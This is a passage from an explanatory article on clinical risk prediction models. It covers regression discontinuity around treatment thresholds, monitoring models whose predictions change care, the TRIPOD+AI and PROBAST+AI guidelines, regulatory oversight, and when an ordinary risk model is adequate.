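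Developers can also fit an ordinary prediction model to each randomised group in a trial to estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient, and participants may stop taking the treatment.

### Patients just above and below a threshold

Trials are slow and expensive, and developers may update a model before its trial has finished. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk reaches a threshold, such as 20%, researchers can instead compare patients just above and just below it. Patients at 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly the same, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the treatment. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

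Doctors rarely follow a threshold strictly, which shrinks the difference in outcomes between patients on either side of it. Suppose 10% of patients just below the threshold take a drug and 6.0% have a heart attack, compared with 40% and 5.7% of those just above it. Dividing the 0.3-point difference in heart attacks by the 30-point difference in treatment gives a reduction of one percentage point for patients whose treatment depended on the threshold. The genetic studies of smoking use the same division.

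*Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* applied the method to British patients with QRISK scores between 10% and 30%, recorded from 2010 to 2013, and compared those above and below 20%. It found little evidence that statins cause harm. Randomised trials agree, which supports the method, but the study tested a drug rather than the value of using QRISK. A comparison at 20% also does not measure the effect of statins on patients with a risk of 5% or 60%, and it fails if doctors re-measure someone's blood pressure to raise the score above 20%.

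The design needs changes if the model or the threshold is updated during the study, because earlier patients' results then affect later patients' scores. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose calculating the score each patient would have received under every version, and comparing patients with similar sets of scores. In one simulation, a clinic kept moving its threshold to refer 30% of patients to a prevention programme. The method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. They tested the method only on simulated outcomes.

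### Monitoring a model that has changed care

Because of the prediction paradox, a successful model can appear wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month. Staff respond by booking early follow-up appointments, and only 15% return. The model now appears to overestimate the risk. If the developers refit it to the new data, it will predict 15%. Staff may then stop booking the appointments, and the rate will go back to 30%.

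Checking only patients who received no extra care avoids part of the problem, but most of these patients had low predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, warn that ignoring this can cause too many false alarms about a model that still works. Their method adds up evidence of errors over time and adjusts its alarm threshold. They also found in simulations that when a model deteriorates, too much trust in it may delay detection. If staff act on every high prediction, no untreated high-risk patients are left to check, as at the clinic that gave statins to everyone with high cholesterol.

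Hospitals also have to decide what monitoring is for. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts measuring a model's performance without bias with limiting the number of patients exposed to a faulty model. These aims can conflict. Hiding the model's scores for some randomly chosen patients would give an unbiased measure of its performance, but if the model works, those patients would lose the benefit.

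Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that hospitals also track treatment decisions and outcomes, including for groups of patients chosen in advance. For the pneumonia model, a hospital could have counted how many people with asthma it sent home and how many of them died. Comparing the results with those from earlier years is only a rough check, because other things change too.

### Reporting guidelines and regulators

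The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published in 2024, is a checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Three of its items concern treatment. Researchers should describe the model's purpose within the care pathway, include treatments when they describe the patients, and, "if relevant", give details of any treatments patients received and how the analysis handled them. A careful reader could work out from this information that QRISK3 predicts risk under current care. But the checklist has no item for stating the treatment conditions under which the predictions hold, which van Geloven and colleagues (2025) want to add. It also covers only reporting, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a model that is unsafe for choosing treatment.

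*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool for judging the quality of a model, has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions are grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis, with no separate section on treatment. The tool defines bias as systematic error in estimates of a model's predictive performance. The pneumonia model's high measured accuracy in hospital patients could be free of such bias and still be no guide to treating patients at home. A reviewer could raise this problem under applicability, a separate heading that covers whether a model suits its intended use.

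Regulators have paid more attention to accuracy than to treatment. When van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency in early 2025, both agencies recommended monitoring AI software after deployment, but mainly its predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a regulator who checked the AUC would have seen an improvement. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues report that more than 90% of FDA-approved AI tools have no prospective surveillance.

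### When an ordinary risk model is enough

Many uses of a prediction don't involve choosing a treatment. The dialysis patient who asks about the future probably wants to know the 43% risk, which assumes the usual chance of a transplant. The patient might also ask about the risk of dying while still waiting for a kidney (34%) or the chance of being alive in ten years without having had a transplant (5%). All three figures describe what happens under existing policy. A health service planning dialysis places needs such figures too, and the 59% to 62% range would mislead it.

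An ordinary model can also be good enough for a treatment decision if the treatment has a modest effect and few patients start it later, as Xu and colleagues' results suggest for statins. Even then, someone has to estimate the error before dismissing it. One model can also account for different drugs in different ways. To help doctors decide about statins, it has to predict the risk without statins, but it can include blood pressure drugs as part of usual care if prescribing is stable.

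The main objection to predicting risk under a stated treatment is that nobody can fully check the assumptions. Patients who receive a transplant are usually healthier than those who stay on dialysis, in ways that records may not capture. Van Geloven and colleagues (2020) adjusted for age, type of dialysis, other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. If the patients who went without a transplant were also sicker in other ways, the estimate of 59% to 62% is too high. The four methods used to produce that range gave similar results, but they would all have shared this error.

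Some warning signs appear in the data. In the MESA study, Boyer and colleagues used three methods to estimate the ordinary model's error in a population without statins, and got 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These estimates should have agreed, so at least one of the supporting models was probably wrong. In an earlier analysis of the same study, they compared their estimate of statins' effect with results from randomised trials. That is a stronger check, but it is possible only where trials exist.

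The same objection applies when doctors use an ordinary model to choose treatment. A doctor who withholds statins because QRISK3 predicts a low risk is assuming that the patient's risk would also be low without statins. Similarly, the Pittsburgh team had to assume that patients at low risk in hospital would be safe at home.
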